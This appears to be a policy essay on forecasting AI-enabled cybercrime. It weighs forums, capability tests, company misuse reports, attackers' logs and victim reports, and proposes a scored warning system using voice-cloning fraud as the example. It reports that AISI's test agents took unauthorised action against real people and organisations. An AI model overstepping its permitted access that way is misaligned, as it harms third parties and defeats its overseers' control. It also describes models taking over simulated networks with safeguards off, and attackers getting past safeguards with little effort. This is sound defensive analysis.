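|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit forums | Curiosity, adverts and some working services | Sometimes before the harm, often with it or after | Members decide what to post, and monitoring companies what to collect | – |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under set conditions | Sometimes before release | The tester, although developers decide who may test a closed model | No, for taking over a network |
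| AI companies' misuse reports | What people do with that company's models | Weeks or months after the misuse | The company | No, for AI-run espionage |
| Logs from attackers' machines | What offenders asked for and received | After somebody recovers the machine or its files | Whoever holds the logs | Partly |
| Victim reports | Harm, though not always the part AI played | Last | Police and other agencies | Unknown for Artex |

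**Capability tests.** AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it too.

AISI then tried a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, so forum members could not yet have shown what it could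 do.

The result does not forecast crime. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Tests also become obsolete quickly, because a test can no longer measure progress once every new model passes it. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Testers also find only the abilities they look for, so a network test would have given no warning of what people did with Grok.

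**Company reports.** Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few, with Claude doing most of the hands-on work. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September, two months before the public heard about it. Dupont and colleagues praise the report as thorough and note its finding that Claude's fabrications made the attacks less effective.

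Forum discussions had suggested the opposite. The threads that Dupont and colleagues collected from the first seven months of 2025 contained more promising ideas for scams than for technical attacks. In April a member of Dread wrote, "You can't (yet?) base your entire operation on AI." That was probably good advice for most of its readers. Five months later, a state's hackers came fairly close to running an operation entirely on AI, and they had no reason to post about it on Dread.

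An AI company sees misuse only of its own models and decides what to publish about it. Its reports also make the company look vigilant and its product look powerful to customers, so outsiders should want to know about the cases it left out.

**Attackers' logs.** AI coding tools often leave a record of the user's requests on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed such records from attackers' machines for Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment company Cisco. Some users were writing malicious software, some were expanding criminal operations, and many were searching for software flaws. Safeguards gave little protection, and most users got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques. The user's skill made the biggest difference to the results. Novices produced programs that worked but did little, and they could not improve them.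 Experts built some impressive tools.

In a way, a forum did come first here, because the same Dread member had written 16 months earlier that people whose AI-written malware worked "actually knew their craft". But other members were predicting that beginners would soon have powerful weapons, and nobody could have told from the forum alone who was right. The logs are much better evidence because they record what people did. They are still biased, because careful offenders leave fewer of them. Also, some of the people looking for flaws wanted the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

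**Victim reports.** *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks to match the record number of software fixes, though the increase had apparently begun by then. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still found no corresponding rise in exploitation on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise and dated it to September. The statements may refer to slightly different things, but they suggest a delay of about two months between the harm and its recognition. The FBI issued its first alert about Artex on 13 November, about three months after the misuse began. By then, attackers had taken the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

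Scanning the internet might have given an earlier warning. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels open to the internet. Of these, 831 had appeared by the time the developer removed the software from GitHub in October. A scan that month could therefore have found several hundred installations, at least two weeks before the FBI's alert. The researchers counted internet addresses, which can change, and some of the installations may belong to security staff, but a count of running software is still better evidence of use than a count of posts.

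### A system that can be proved wrong

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations in months rather than years. The marked rise in Britain began three months later, which fits the warning, but almost any increase would have fitted because the alliance had not defined in advance how large a change would count. Dupont and colleagues' proposal for live forum monitoring also lacks a threshold, and it includes no way of scoring the alarms.

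A testable system would have the seven parts in this table. The example is fraud by callers who clone a particular person's voice in real time, and its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Voice-cloning example |
|---|---|
| Named capability | Holding a live two-minute phone conversation in a particular person's voice, using under a minute of recorded speech |
| Signal defined in advance | The success rate of software that anyone can download, or buy for under £50, in a blind listening test with the person's relatives and colleagues |
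| Threshold | At least half the listeners accept the clone, in two separate rounds of 100 calls |
| Stated lead time | Losses in Britain will reach £10 million a quarter between 6 and 18 months after the alarm |
| Responsible recipient | A named official at the financial regulator, who must answer publicly within 14 days |
| Planned response | Banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and ring customers back on a known number before sending a large payment to a new recipient |
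| Published scores | A yearly list of every alarm and every missed harm |

The listening test measures what the software can do, because forum discussion of deepfake fraud has lagged behind the fraud itself. The forum members in Dupont and colleagues' study discussed giving scam call centres synthetic voices with a familiar local accent, not cloning the voices of victims' relatives. Forums could still help confirm an alarm, because investigators who find a voice-cloning service on sale there can buy it and run the same test on it.

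Somebody would have to build the test. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, a voice software company, but AISI's published framework for measuring fraud misuse covers only text. The test would also need a fixed limit on computing for each attempt, because AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears.

Measuring the harm is harder, because victims may not know that a voice was cloned and few people record their phone calls. Police could ask a random sample of phone fraud victims whether the caller sounded like a specific person they know, and whether that person has denied making the call. Counting the cases where both answers are yes would include the occasional human mimic, but it wouldn't require analysing any audio.

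A warning that prevents fraud will look like a false alarm unless the system counts attempts as well as losses. If ring-back checks stop 3,000 cloned-voice payments in a quarter, the warning was correct even if hardly anyone lost money. The regulator could also have some banks start the checks a few months before others and compare losses between the two groups, although a long delay would be hard to justify once the threat was clear.

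Suppose the system tracks 20 capabilities for five years and raises 8 alarms. Harm follows 5 of the alarms within the stated time, and 2 other capabilities lead to harm without one. Then 63 percent of the alarms were right, and the system caught 5 of the 7 harms. Raising an alarm for every capability would have been right only 35 percent of the time, so the system apparently does better than that. But with only eight alarms, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. Five years is a long time to wait for such an imprecise estimate, which is a reason to start with abilities that testers can score every few months.

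Who receives a warning matters as much as the warning itself. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to all organisations. Such general advice is useful, but no specific person has to act on it by a set date.

### The costs of watching

Forum monitoring collects posts by students, journalists and teenagers as well as offenders, and asking how a crime works is usually legal. Monitoring by AI companies is more intrusive because it covers private conversations, in which people may discuss their health or marriages. Capability tests and internet scans should come first because they don't require reading anyone's messages. A government that wants more than that should have to name the capability it is looking for, and should keep counts and prices rather than profiles of the people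 posting.

Capability tests carry a different risk because the agents being tested may break into real systems. During one routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A testing programme should therefore budget for containment from the start.

Warnings can also draw new users to the tools they describe. In early November 2026 researchers knew of about 1,600 exposed Artex installations, and by December the count was more than 8,000. News coverage may have attracted new users, but the two counts may have used different methods, and copies of the software were already spreading. Publicity probably did more good than harm in this case, because the tool was public and defenders needed to recognise it. For an obscure criminal chatbot with a few dozen customers, it would be better to notify the companies at risk privately.

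Offenders adapt once they know someone is watching. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) advises defenders to look for the word "artex" in network traffic, but warns that attackers may disguise such labels. In April 2025 a member of the Russian-language forum XSS told others to treat every new chat with an AI as an interview at the police station. Other offenders will switch to models that run on their own computers. Such adaptation affects capability tests less because offenders take no part in them.

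Vendors gain from warnings whether or not harm follows. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that AI was behind 80 percent of ransomware, a figure that security professionals quickly debunked. Public agencies can overstate threats as well. In its December notice, the FBI calls the recent attacks "Super Intelligence"-enabled, less than two weeks after the NCSC explained that they exploited familiar weaknesses. Whoever scores the warnings should therefore neither issue them nor sell monitoring. In the meantime, customers can apply some pressure by asking any company that sells forecasts for a dated list of last year's forecasts, including those that did not come true.
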